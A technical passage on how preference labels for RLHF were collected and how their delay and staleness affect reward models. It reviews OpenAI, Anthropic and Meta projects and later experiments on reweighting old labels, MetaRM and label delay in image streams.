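Scale AI did catch a similar shortcut in the descriptive-writing task. The most descriptive of the four continuations was usually also the longest, so people could pass the test questions by always picking the longest, and they earned far more this way than by reading. The company noticed falling quality in an audit and saw that people were spending less time per task. It then added test questions on which the longest answer was wrong. Nobody added similar test questions for summaries, where a copied answer would be wrong. Ziegler and colleagues say they missed the problem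 because the online setting made quality control harder.

### Online labels compared with labels on the original model

To test whether fresh labels were worth this trouble, the team also trained policies "offline", using only labels on answers from the original GPT-2. Fresh labels made no difference on the two writing tasks. With 5,000 labels, the online policy won 50% of comparisons against the offline policy on sentiment and 52% on descriptiveness.

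The online policy did better on summaries. Ziegler and colleagues' introduction says annotators preferred it 71% of the time on TL;DR, but their detailed results give 64%, and 65% on CNN/Daily Mail. They also report that the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate. This fits the earlier account of stale labels, since old labels are less relevant to the outputs of a policy that has to move far from GPT-2.

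The 64% and 71% figures are uncertain because each compares one run with one other run, and training runs vary a lot. On TL;DR, the online policy with 60,000 labels beat the online policy with 30,000 only 40% of the time. Unless the extra labels did harm, chance produced that 60–40 gap, which is nearly as large as 64–36. The judges also came from the same workforce that had labelled the training data, so a policy could have won by learning their shortcut more thoroughly.

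The offline result is also a limited guide to choosing between online and batched collection. Even the offline labels came through the fast system, because the team had assumed at the start that online collection would be crucial. The offline policy therefore relied on old labels that had not received slower, better checking. It also never got labels on its own later answers, which batching would provide.

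Ziegler and colleagues concluded that batches were the right middle ground. They planned to label the original model's answers first, then freeze the reward model while the policy trained between batches. Each batch could take as long as the checks required. They also wanted simpler software, because a bug in the online system's labelling, reward modelling or policy training would break the whole run.

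### Large batches and closer supervision

Stiennon and colleagues followed this plan loosely. They switched to comparisons of two summaries and trained four generations of reward model, each on all the labels collected up to that point. The sources they list add up to training sets of about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700 comparisons.

Fewer than a quarter of the final 64,700 comparisons include a summary from a policy trained against a reward model. The rest compare summaries from earlier stages, from people, or from a method that generates many summaries and keeps the one with the highest score. These labels are very stale compared with those in the online system. But the last batch included over 4,000 comparisons from each of two policies, whose KL divergences from the supervised starting model were 9.4 and 19.0. The smaller of the two final policies had a KL divergence of 18.0. The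 annotators had therefore already judged summaries from a policy about as far from the starting model as this one, though the two policies had not necessarily changed in the same way.

When the team weakened the KL penalty and trained much further against a frozen reward model, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. OpenAI's post on the project shows one such summary, of a post by a man who wants to take up gymnastics. The summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

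The larger change was in how the team worked with annotators. It hired about 80 contractors and, OpenAI reports, paid them by the hour regardless of how many summaries they judged. During paid training, new annotators could immediately see, for some items, which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before comparing two summaries, annotators wrote down their interpretation of each without having seen the original post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. They could ask questions in a shared chat room, and researchers sometimes discussed disagreements with them on video calls.

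On one subset of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% (±2 points) of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% (±4 points) of the time. These ranges overlap, so the difference doesn't show that annotators matched the researchers better than the researchers matched each other. Over the whole training set, annotators agreed with researchers about 73% of the time.

These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2019, since random choice between two summaries already gives 50%. A rough correction is to ask how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement each pair covers, which is (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance):

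| Project | Who is compared | Agreement | Chance | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, TL;DR | Two researchers | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, TL;DR | Researcher and annotator | 38% or 46% | 25% | 0.17 or 0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, subset | Two researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, subset | Researcher and annotator | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
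| Stiennon and colleagues, all training data | Researcher and annotator | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |

Agreement among researchers was about the same in both projects, which suggests that the task hadn't become much easier. The annotators went from far below that level to about the same level. Using researcher agreement to correct for task difficulty is crude, particularly because the 2020 figures leave out comparisons where either person was indifferent, but the gap to be explained is large.

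Batching also gave the team time to collect more than one label per comparison, but Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one so that they could cover more comparisons. Taking the majority of three annotators had raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Reward models were more accurate when trained with the low-confidence labels than without them, and excluding the annotators with poorer agreement did not help.

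### Labeller drift

When labelling takes longer, the criteria annotators apply can gradually change as new people join and experienced ones settle into habits. Stiennon and colleagues call this "labeller drift". Labels from the first and last batches may then follow different standards, even if the annotators were careful.

Something similar had already happened in an early version of the online project, where annotators rated each answer from 1 to 10. Ziegler and colleagues found that the ratings drifted during training as people got used to the policy's changing output. Comparisons avoid part of the problem, because a general rise in standards affects both answers. They don't help if annotators start to care more about coverage than brevity, for example.

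To check whether annotators' judgments changed over time, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between a summary from their supervised model and the human-written one in most batches. Neither source changed, so a shift in how often annotators preferred one would suggest a change in the annotators. That rate stayed roughly constant, within noise.

This check takes little effort but is fairly narrow. If a batch contained 400 such comparisons, the rate would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a small drift would be undetectable. Annotators could also change how they judge the longer summaries of later policies without changing how they judge these two sources. A bias present from the first batch, such as a preference for copied sentences, would not show up as drift.

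### Other changes in the 2020 project

The 2020 policies were clearly better. Annotators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. But besides batching the labelling and changing how it treated annotators, the project used models of up to 6.7 billion parameters instead of 774 million, filtered the Reddit posts, and altered the training algorithm. Some of the measured improvement also came from the policies learning to write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowers the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's win rate against human summaries from 70% to 65%.

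Even the end of wholesale copying may have had little to do with the move to batches. Stiennon and colleagues started their policies from a model trained on human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had tried the same starting point in the online system, and that policy copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on TL;DR and 30% on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 71% and 98% without it. It was also much less accurate, with 11 of 30 summaries accurate on TL;DR and 20 of 30 on CNN/Daily Mail, and their annotators preferred the copying policy by 80 to 20 on TL;DR.

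Batching probably helped with labelling, since it is hard to discuss a disagreement with a labeller when the label is due in half an hour. But an online system could also have had hourly pay, better instructions and a training period. To separate the effect of batching from the effect of these other changes, OpenAI would have had to test the 2020 labellers at the 2019 pace or the 2019 labellers in batches, and it reported neither test.

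## Weekly collection at Anthropic and Meta

Two later projects, both on general-purpose chat assistants, used a weekly cycle, much slower than OpenAI's half-hour turnaround. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes about five weeks of this at Anthropic, and *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes 14 weekly batches at Meta.

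Anthropic's annotators held open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn they saw two answers and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. In a separate task they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. The team mostly let the annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so there was no detailed policy to check a label against.

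### Choosing annotators by their writing

Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would be good judges of its answers. They started with US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 of these workers had produced roughly 80% of the data, so the team read their dialogues and kept working with those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. They vetted freelancers from another site, Upwork, in a similarly light way.

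The team measured label quality only in retrospect. Researchers and annotators agreed on around 63% of about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues call poor compared with Stiennon and colleagues' project. On the scale used above for OpenAI's projects, 63% is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement, while Stiennon and colleagues' annotators were about halfway. By the earlier conversion, 63% agreement implies an annotator error rate of 25% to 37%, depending on how accurate the researchers were.

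A sample of 320 has a margin of error of about ±5 points. The researchers also suspect that these pairs were unusually hard, since their reward model scored several points lower on them than on the full test set. But near-ties are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the team had already dropped every comparison in which the annotator gave the weakest rating for strength of preference.

At least some of the annotators' errors seem to have averaged out. The largest reward model, trained to predict their choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. But annotators also shared some mistakes, such as often preferring answers with links that didn't work, even though the instructions warned that the model often invented web addresses.

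### Why Anthropic did not filter by agreement

Repeated items and test questions were awkward to use because each annotator wrote their own side of the conversation. Bai and colleagues tried having annotators review each other's conversations and rate the answers at each turn. Agreement was a poor measure of conversation quality, because people who brought up difficult topics often got lower scores.

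Suppose one annotator asks for pasta recipes and another asks for help with a dispute over a lease. A reviewer can easily see which recipe is better, but might reasonably disagree with the second annotator about which legal advice is better. A rule that removed annotators with low agreement would remove the second annotator and skew the dataset toward easy comparisons like the recipes. The frequent model updates made agreement scores even less reliable, since an annotator's score could change just because the model's answers had changed.

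The team also considered judging annotators by how well they reviewed other people's conversations, but the results didn't match its own spot checks. It had no reliable way to tell a careless annotator from a careful one who asked hard questions. In the end it relied on the variety of the data and the "wisdom of the crowd" to make up for lighter checking. Anthropic later published the data as HH-RLHF, and other researchers have audited the labels.

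### A new policy every week

In the last phase of the project, the cycle went roughly as follows:

1. The team put its best policies into the annotators' interface.
2. Annotators talked to them and labelled their answers.
3. The team added the new labels to all the earlier ones and trained new reward models.
4. It trained new policies against those reward models and put them into the interface.

The policies stayed fixed while annotators labelled their answers, so what Bai and colleagues call "iterated online" training was batched collection with a short cycle. It produced 22,000 comparisons, about 4,400 a week, on top of 96,000 earlier ones about helpfulness. Even at the end, the new comparisons made up less than a fifth of the helpfulness data.

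Each cycle trained a new model instead of continuing with the old one, which limits the damage from a week of faulty labels. Deleting those labels before the next cycle removes most of their influence, unlike in Ziegler and colleagues' continuous system. However, answers from any policy trained on the faulty labels stay in the dataset.

The team often ran several snapshots at once. These were saved copies of models from different points in training or from different weeks. RLHF tends to make a policy's answers more alike, so a single snapshot would have given annotators less variety to judge. Mixing snapshots also let the team see which one people preferred. It accepted that some of each week's labels would be stale, because they were for answers from older models.

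### Iterated training compared with static training

Annotators clearly preferred the final policy to one trained on the "static" dataset, which contains only the labels from before this phase. But the comparison is confounded. The final policy had about 20% more data, and its training was more stable because it reused each sample more often. Its reward model could also process twice as much of each conversation.

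Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment, training two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. The first policy's comparisons used only answers from the project's original model. The second's used answers drawn equally from that model, the weekly policies, and rejection sampling, in which the system generates several answers (usually 16) and shows only those the reward model scores highest. Annotators clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

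This rules out dataset size and training settings as explanations, but it doesn't show that freshness made the difference. The mixture also contained better and more varied answers, and a third of it came from rejection sampling, which doesn't require retraining the policy every week. The team also thinks annotator quality probably improved during the project. Separating these causes requires controlled tests of staleness, which other researchers have since run.

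### Fourteen batches for Llama 2

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two answers from different versions of the model. They also rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). Meta used separate guidelines and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

Unlike Anthropic, Meta selected annotators partly by how often they agreed with its own team. Candidates took four tests. In one, they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions and had to match the team's preferences on more than 26. The team also discarded any safety comparison in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one, assuming that people would prefer the safe one. This removes obvious mistakes, along with any sincere judgment that the safe answer was useless.

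The 14 batches contained 1,418,091 comparisons in total. Batch size grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last, as new annotators joined and existing ones got faster. This growth kept the dataset fairly fresh, since 55% of the labels came from the last four batches, compared with 29% if all batches had been the same size.

Touvron and colleagues considered fresh labels essential, and before each new round of training they collected labels on answers from the latest models. They also kept the old labels and public datasets about other models' answers, and saw no harm from the public data. Training the third version of the policy only on the best answers from the second made it worse at writing rhyming poems. They say that adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed this, but they give no figures.

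Reward-model accuracy generally rose as the batches accumulated, and it hadn't levelled off by the end. It varied far more with the strength of the preference:

| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
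| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Accuracy at the bottom rating is barely above chance, but that doesn't necessarily mean the reward model is flawed, because a prediction counts as correct only if it matches one annotator's choice. If 55% of people prefer A, even a perfect reward model matches a randomly chosen person only 55% of the time.

Meta also used the ratings in training, by changing the loss to

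−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

The margin m was larger for stronger preferences, so the reward model had to score the two responses in those pairs further apart. In one version, m ranged from 1 for "significantly better" to 0 for "negligibly better". This raised average accuracy only from 62.5% to 63.0%, with the largest gain on the clearest pairs. A version with larger margins did no better overall and slightly worse on near-ties.

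### Why near-ties grow as a model improves

Over the 14 batches, the share of pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while the share of strong preferences fell. Touvron and colleagues explain that as the models improved, annotators more often had to choose between two equally good answers.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts more disagreement when the gap between two answers' scores shrinks. If every answer's score rose by the same amount, it would predict as much disagreement as before. Training shrinks the gap by removing the worst answers, which Touvron and colleagues saw happen from one version of the model to the next. Pairs with one good answer and one terrible one then become rare.

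If the score gap falls from 2 to 0.5, the expected majority share falls from σ(2) = 88% to σ(0.5) = 62%. Agreement between two annotators, p² + (1 − p)², falls with it:

| Score gap | Expected share preferring the better answer | Two annotators agree | Majority of three picks the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 96% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | 68% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

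The annotators in this table are no less careful on close pairs. Converting their agreement into an error rate with the formula given earlier would give 12% at a gap of 2 and 38% at a gap of 0.5, which could be misread as the annotators becoming three times as careless. Extra opinions also help less on close pairs. Asking three people instead of one removes about two thirds of the wrong choices at a gap of 2, but only about 15% at a gap of 0.5.

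A reward model's measured accuracy can fall for the same reason. If the four ratings, from strongest to weakest, make up 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of an early test set, Meta's helpfulness figures give an average accuracy of about 68%. If the shares change to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the average drops to 62%, even though the model's accuracy on each kind of pair is unchanged.

Anthropic saw a decline of this kind. Its final reward model agreed with annotators on 74% of pairs from the original model, 70% of those from rejection sampling and 67% of those from the weekly policies. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart. The reward model was also trained on fewer examples from the weekly policies than from either of the other sources, which could explain part of the drop.

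Meta's batches don't isolate the effect either. The team asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones, and deliberately collected more long conversations over time. New annotators also kept joining. Any of these changes could have made annotators less sure of their choices.

Meta's final evaluation avoids the problem of prompts and staff changing over many weeks. Three annotators judged each pair of answers from two models. They agreed less when the models had similar win rates, as with the largest Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT, and more when one model was clearly better. Agreement scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement.

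When annotators instead rated single answers for safety, they agreed more on models that rarely broke the rules, and agreement averaged 0.92 for Llama 2-Chat. Nearly all annotators give the same rating when nearly every answer is safe. A better model can therefore raise agreement on ratings against a fixed standard while lowering agreement on comparisons.

Developers can make comparisons easier by showing answers that differ more. Meta varied both the model version and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. However, answers from older versions or unusual settings are less like those of the policy the team is about to train.

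### What a labelling contract adds to the delay

Weekly collection can begin only once annotators are ready. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert describes the steps a team must complete first if it buys labels from an outside vendor. The team has to find a vendor with capacity, and a newcomer may wait because vendors tend to favour big budgets and famous customers. The team and the vendor then agree on instructions, which can be long documents full of priorities and corner cases. These steps add to the wait for annotators in high-demand subjects.

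None of this makes labels stale, because the answers don't exist yet. A team can give annotators a newer model on the first day if one is ready and the instructions still suit it. If the new model makes mistakes that the instructions don't cover, the first batches will be noisier.

During the early calibration weeks, annotators may start the next batch while the team is still reviewing the last one. If a badly worded rule affects the first week's labels and the team takes four more days to find it, annotators will have followed it for 11 days. At a steady pace, that is about a quarter of the labelling in a six-week contract. Starting with small batches reduces this loss. Meta's first two batches held only 1.6% of its comparisons, so it could have discarded both and lost little data.

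Review is also slow if the team can't use the data straight away. Lambert stresses that the training code, evaluations and plans must be in place before the first delivery, or the vendor will wait a long time for the feedback it needs. Labels that don't fit into the pipeline often sit unused until they are out of date. Teams hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Some see no improvement but must spend the remaining weeks collecting labels on answers from models they don't trust, because the contract is still running.

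Lambert is describing his experience of a fast-moving market. His example of a six-week schedule is for a fairly small contract, worth about $500,000, and he says larger ones can look very different. He expects the process to become more automated as developers use AI models for more of the judging.

### What is known about current practice

Anthropic's and Meta's accounts are three to four years old, and RLHF is a smaller part of training now than it was then. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert describes it as the main part of one of three stages that follow a language model's initial training. The other two are training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. Program checks don't depend on human preferences, so they avoid the label noise discussed here, though a faulty check can still give the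 wrong result.

According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models. Developers also gather preferences inside their products, for example by showing a ChatGPT user two answers and asking which is better. Depending on the product, a company may train on these choices or only use them to compare models. Besides comparisons, developers buy other human work, particularly prompts and very difficult tasks.

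Lambert calls preference collection one of the most opaque parts of the pipeline. As of 2026, he knows of no openly released model that comes with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. The largest recent public datasets of human preferences connected with a model come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. He also says that nobody outside the companies knows how they divide the work between human and AI judges for their latest models. The error rates and delays measured at Anthropic and Meta may therefore not apply to the newest models, since an AI judge can return a label in seconds and makes different mistakes from a person.

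## Experiments on reward models trained on an older policy's answers

Newer data did better in Anthropic's controlled comparison, but it also contained better and more varied answers. Later experiments separate these causes more cleanly by replacing the annotators with a large reward model whose judgments are defined as correct. Researchers can then vary which policy's answers are labelled without careless labelling affecting the results.

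### How a correct label becomes less useful

Suppose people prefer answers of about 250 words, and an answer of L words has a true score of −((L − 250)/100)². The current policy writes answers of 100 to 200 words. Annotators compare 100-word answers with 200-word ones and prefer the longer one 88% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a score gap of 2. A simple reward model learns that every extra 100 words adds 2 points, which fits the labels perfectly. Training against this reward model then lengthens the policy's answers to 400 words.

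| Lengths compared | True share preferring the longer answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 words | 88% | 88% |
| 200 and 300 words | 50% | 88% |
| 300 and 400 words | 12% | 88% |

Annotators can't provide the labels that could correct the reward model until the policy has written 400-word answers, so in a weekly pipeline those labels arrive in the next cycle. If training continues in the meantime, the answers get even longer.

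Whether to keep the old labels once the new ones arrive depends on what the reward model can learn. A model that can only learn "longer is better" or "shorter is better" would do best without the old labels. If it trained on equal numbers of old and new labels, they would cancel out and it would learn that length doesn't matter. A more flexible model could learn that 250 words is best and would benefit from both sets.

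### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this choice along with two others. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models 70 or 160 million, and their simulated annotator 7 billion. Each of four rounds went as follows:

1. The latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the simulated annotator picked the better answer in each pair.
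2. A new reward model trained on the labels.
3. The policy trained against the reward model for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty.
4. The simulated annotator scored the policy's answers to 2,000 other instructions, so the team could see when the two sets of scores diverged.

The team compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

| Choice | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
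| Labels | Pool all rounds, use only the latest, or sample equally from every round without increasing the total | Pooling did best, and sampling slightly beat using only the latest |
| Reward models | Use the latest, average the scores of all of them, take their lowest score, or average their parameters | Little difference between the latest and the averages at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, averaging scores or taking the lowest came close to pooling the labels |
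| Policy's starting point | The original model, the previous round's policy, or a blend of that policy and its own starting point | The original model was the most reliable |

The clearest evidence about staleness comes from the runs that used only the latest labels and restarted the policy from the original model each round. The first and fourth rounds had the same number of labels and the same starting policy, but the first round's labels were for the original model's answers, while the fourth round's were for answers from the policy trained in round three. In the first round, quality collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and the annotator's average score fell below zero. In the fourth round, the average score stayed positive even at high divergence. Labels therefore helped more when they were for answers like those the policy was about to write. This setting had four runs,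 while the others had eight.

Old labels were still useful, though. Pooling them with new ones did better than using only the latest labels, particularly at KL divergences of 50 to 200. Some of this improvement came from quantity, since the pooled reward model had four times as many labels by the fourth round. But the equal-sized sample of pooled labels also did slightly better than the latest labels alone. A likely reason is that a policy restarted from the original model produces the same kinds of answers again before it reaches new ones, so the reward model needs to score both accurately.

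Restarting the policy also mattered. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy instead, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average score no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Blending the parameters steadily improved the average score, but the worst runs still failed to recover. Fresh labels can correct a reward model without correcting a policy that has already learned from that model's errors, which supports Anthropic's practice of training a new policy in each cycle.

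The gains shrank with each round and began to level off after three. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds, whatever the team chose. Three rounds isn't necessarily a general limit, because the experiments used tiny models and only 1,000 labels per round. Meta's reward models were still improving after 14 much larger batches.

### Reweighting old labels towards the current policy

If new labels are slow to arrive, a team can try to make better use of old ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give more weight to old pairs of answers that the current policy would be likely to write. They argue that a reward model of limited flexibility can't fit all answers equally well, and that ordinary training favors the old policy's answers, even with unlimited labels on them.

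Their method works in stages:

1. Collect labels on the starting policy's answers and train an ordinary reward model.
2. Train the policy against it for 100,000 samples.
3. Calculate how likely each old answer is under the current policy and under the starting policy.
4. Retrain the reward model on the same labels, weighting each pair by the ratio of those probabilities.
5. Continue training the policy, with the KL penalty now measured from the current policy instead of the original one. Repeat from step 3 if needed.

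The weighted loss is the average over all labelled pairs of

−w log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where

w = [π_now(chosen) × π_now(rejected)] / [π_old(chosen) × π_old(rejected)]

and π(answer) is the probability that a policy writes that answer to the given prompt. The full ratio also includes the chance of getting each prompt and the chance that a person prefers the chosen answer. Both cancel, because neither depends on the policy. The method therefore assumes that people would still make the same judgments, and it can't correct labels that a new guideline has reversed.

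As an example, suppose 5% of the old policy's answers were long, 60% of the current policy's are, and nothing else has changed. The weights would be:

| Pair | Share of old pairs | Weight of each pair | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both short | 90.25% | 0.18 | 16% |
| One short, one long | 9.5% | 5.1 | 48% |
| Both long | 0.25% | 144 | 36% |

The last column matches what the current policy would produce, without any new labels. Reweighting only works if the old policy sometimes wrote long answers. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so the ratio is always defined in theory, but reweighting can't add long answers to a dataset that has none.

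Ackermann and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator and measured how often it preferred the policy's answers to reference answers from the dataset:

| Task and policy | Ordinary RLHF | One reweighting | Two reweightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
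| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs and the others are single runs. The improvements are large on summaries but small enough on chat that chance could explain some of them. In a separate run with up to four reweightings, the win rate levelled off at about 75%.

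### Why the weights become unstable

In the example above, 10,000 old pairs would include only about 25 in which both answers are long, and these would carry 36% of the weight. The weighted dataset would be about as informative as 184 equally weighted pairs, by a standard formula for effective sample size. It would also be more sensitive to label noise, since a wrong label on one of the 25 would count as much as about 800 wrong labels on pairs of short answers.

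This problem is worse with real answers, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). If the current policy makes each token 5% more likely, a 100-token answer becomes about 130 times more likely, and a pair of such answers gets a weight of about 17,000. If each token is 5% less likely, the pair's weight is about 0.00004. As the policies diverge, a few pairs dominate the loss.

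Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reward model's excess error that is proportional to the largest possible weight. The part of the bound that reflects random variation falls with the square root of the number of labels, so offsetting a tenfold increase in the largest weight takes 100 times as many labels.

To avoid this, they flatten the weights in their language-model experiments, replacing w with

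(w / (0.9 + 0.1w))^0.001

The resulting weights vary very little. No pair can get a weight above about 1.002, however much more likely it has become, and a pair that has become e^100 times less likely still gets about 0.9. The weights therefore change the reward model's training much less than the theory requires, so it is unclear where the improvement comes from.

One ablation suggests that much of the method's gain comes from measuring the KL penalty from a more recent policy. With the original reward model and only that change, the win rate on summaries rose from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 68.6% for the full method with one reweighting. Each figure comes from a single run, so the 1.1-point difference could be chance. A second reweighting brought the full method to 71.7%. Weakening the penalty in ordinary RLHF didn't match the full method, so the benefit of moving the reference point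 doesn't come only from loosening the penalty.

The better evidence for reweighting itself is a small demonstration in which each "answer" is a point on a plane and the weights are not flattened. Ordinary training stalled, while reweighting led to a nearly optimal policy after three stages. But a plane is much easier to cover with examples than the space of possible answers.

The method also requires the probability of every answer under the policy that wrote it. This probability is not available for answers from people or other companies' models, which many preference datasets include.

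### MetaRM and unlabelled new answers

Dou, Liu and colleagues, in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, also reuse old labels, but their method, MetaRM, uses the current policy's answers as well. After RLHF, their reward model gave nearly equal scores to different answers to the same prompt, which they took as a sign that it could no longer distinguish between them.

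Each step of MetaRM's training does the following:

1. Take several unlabelled answers from the current policy to each of a set of prompts, and measure how far apart the reward model scores them.
2. Temporarily adjust the reward model's parameters in the direction that spreads those scores out.
3. Calculate the usual loss on old labelled pairs with the adjusted parameters.
4. Apply the resulting gradient to the original parameters.

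The effect is to learn more from old pairs whose lessons also help to separate the new answers. The team tested this with Llama 2 models of 7 billion parameters, using Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and OpenAI's summarisation data. People compared the answers with those of the supervised model that training had started from, and the policy won this often:

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
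|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 63% | 65% | 57% |
| 3 | 72% | 69% | 63% |
| 4 | 68% | 65% | 77% |
| 5 | not reported | not reported | 69% |

The win rates in all three columns rise and then fall. With only 100 prompts per comparison, each win rate has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so no single drop is convincing. GPT-4's judgments of the same comparisons also show a drop in each task. A limit to improvement would be unsurprising, because no new human judgments are added after the start.

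Spreading scores apart also gives the reward model no information about which answer is better. In the length example, the reward model already scores the 400-word answer well above the 300-word one, even though the 300-word answer is better. MetaRM's measure of separation would be just as high if the order were reversed. Nearly equal scores may be correct, since RLHF tends to make a policy's answers more alike. Dou and colleagues show that MetaRM keeps its accuracy on the old kind of pair and spreads out the scores of new answers, but they don't report how often it ranks new answers correctly.

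### Label delay in streams of images

None of these three experiments tests a policy that keeps changing while it waits for labels. Researchers have tested that situation in online continual learning, where a model classifies a stream of examples while learning from them. Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, used streams of images in chronological order. At each step, the model classifies a new batch of images, then receives the labels for the batch from d steps earlier and trains on them. The researchers tried delays of 10, 50 and 100 steps, with equal computation per step.

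Their basic model simply waits for the labels. It lost the following accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without delay:

| Delay in steps | Where a photo was taken | Which landmark it shows | Sex of a student in a yearbook portrait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 5 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 20.5 |
| 100 | 8.6 | 9.3 | 34 |

On the first two tasks, the first ten steps of delay caused over half the loss in accuracy. For photo locations, ten steps is about 1,300 images in a stream of 39 million, and accuracy was only 20.2% even without delay. On the yearbook portraits, which run from 1930 to 2013, every model's accuracy fell when long hair and afros became common among male students. The model with a three-year delay recovered quickly, while those with delays of 17 and 34 years took much longer.

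Botos and colleagues let the models make up to eight times as many updates per step, but this recovered only part of the performance lost to delay. On the photo-location data, the extra updates gave almost no benefit to the model with a delay of 100 steps. On the landmark data, they improved the delayed models at about the same rate, but those models remained well behind the model without delay.

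The team's own remedy, which resembles importance weighting, trains on old labelled images that look like the newest unlabelled ones. At a delay of ten steps, it recovered all of the lost accuracy on landmarks, but only a third on photo locations and about 1% on yearbook portraits. At 100 steps, the figures were 87%, 16% and zero. The claim in the paper's abstract that the method "successfully recovers the accuracy of the non-delayed counterpart" is true of only some of these tests.

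### What carries over to preference labels

The size of these losses doesn't carry over to preference pipelines. Images of the same category tend to arrive in bursts, so a model with immediate labels can do well partly by guessing whatever was common a moment ago. Even a short delay prevents this, which may be why the first ten steps cause such large losses. A preference pipeline normally mixes its prompts, so guessing from recent labels wouldn't help in the same way.

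The effect of label delay in RLHF should also depend on how fast the policy changes. In *When Does Oversampling Help?*, a study of data streams in which one class is rare, Awad and Sengar (2026) divide the delay by the number of examples over which the change takes place. On artificial streams with ratios of 0.25, 1 and 2, predictions generally got worse as the ratio rose. For RLHF, a rough equivalent would be the number of policy updates made between generating an answer and using its label, divided by the number it takes for the policy's answers to change substantially. Because a team controls how fast its policy changes, it can lower this ratio by training more slowly as well as by getting labels sooner. Freezing the policy brings the ratio to zero.

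However, the same amount of change could do more harm in RLHF, because training pushes a policy towards whatever answers the reward model overrates, whereas hairstyles changed independently of the classifier. Extra computation brought little benefit on the image streams at long delays, but extra training against a stale reward model can lower true quality, as Wolf and colleagues saw in their first round.

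These are arguments by analogy. A direct test would be to train several copies of the same language model, give each copy the same human labels after a different number of updates, and compare the results.

### Stale rollouts are a different problem

Large reinforcement learning systems often generate the policy's training answers, called rollouts, on one set of machines and update the policy on another, so that neither has to wait. The policy is then updated on answers from a copy of itself that is some updates old. This is also called staleness, but it is different from label delay, which concerns the answers used to train the reward model.

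A team can train its policy on outdated answers without relying on outdated human labels, and vice versa. If a program checks solutions to mathematics problems, there are no human labels to go stale, but the solutions may still come from a policy eight updates old. A team can also update its policy only on answers from the newest version but score them with a reward model trained on last month's labels.

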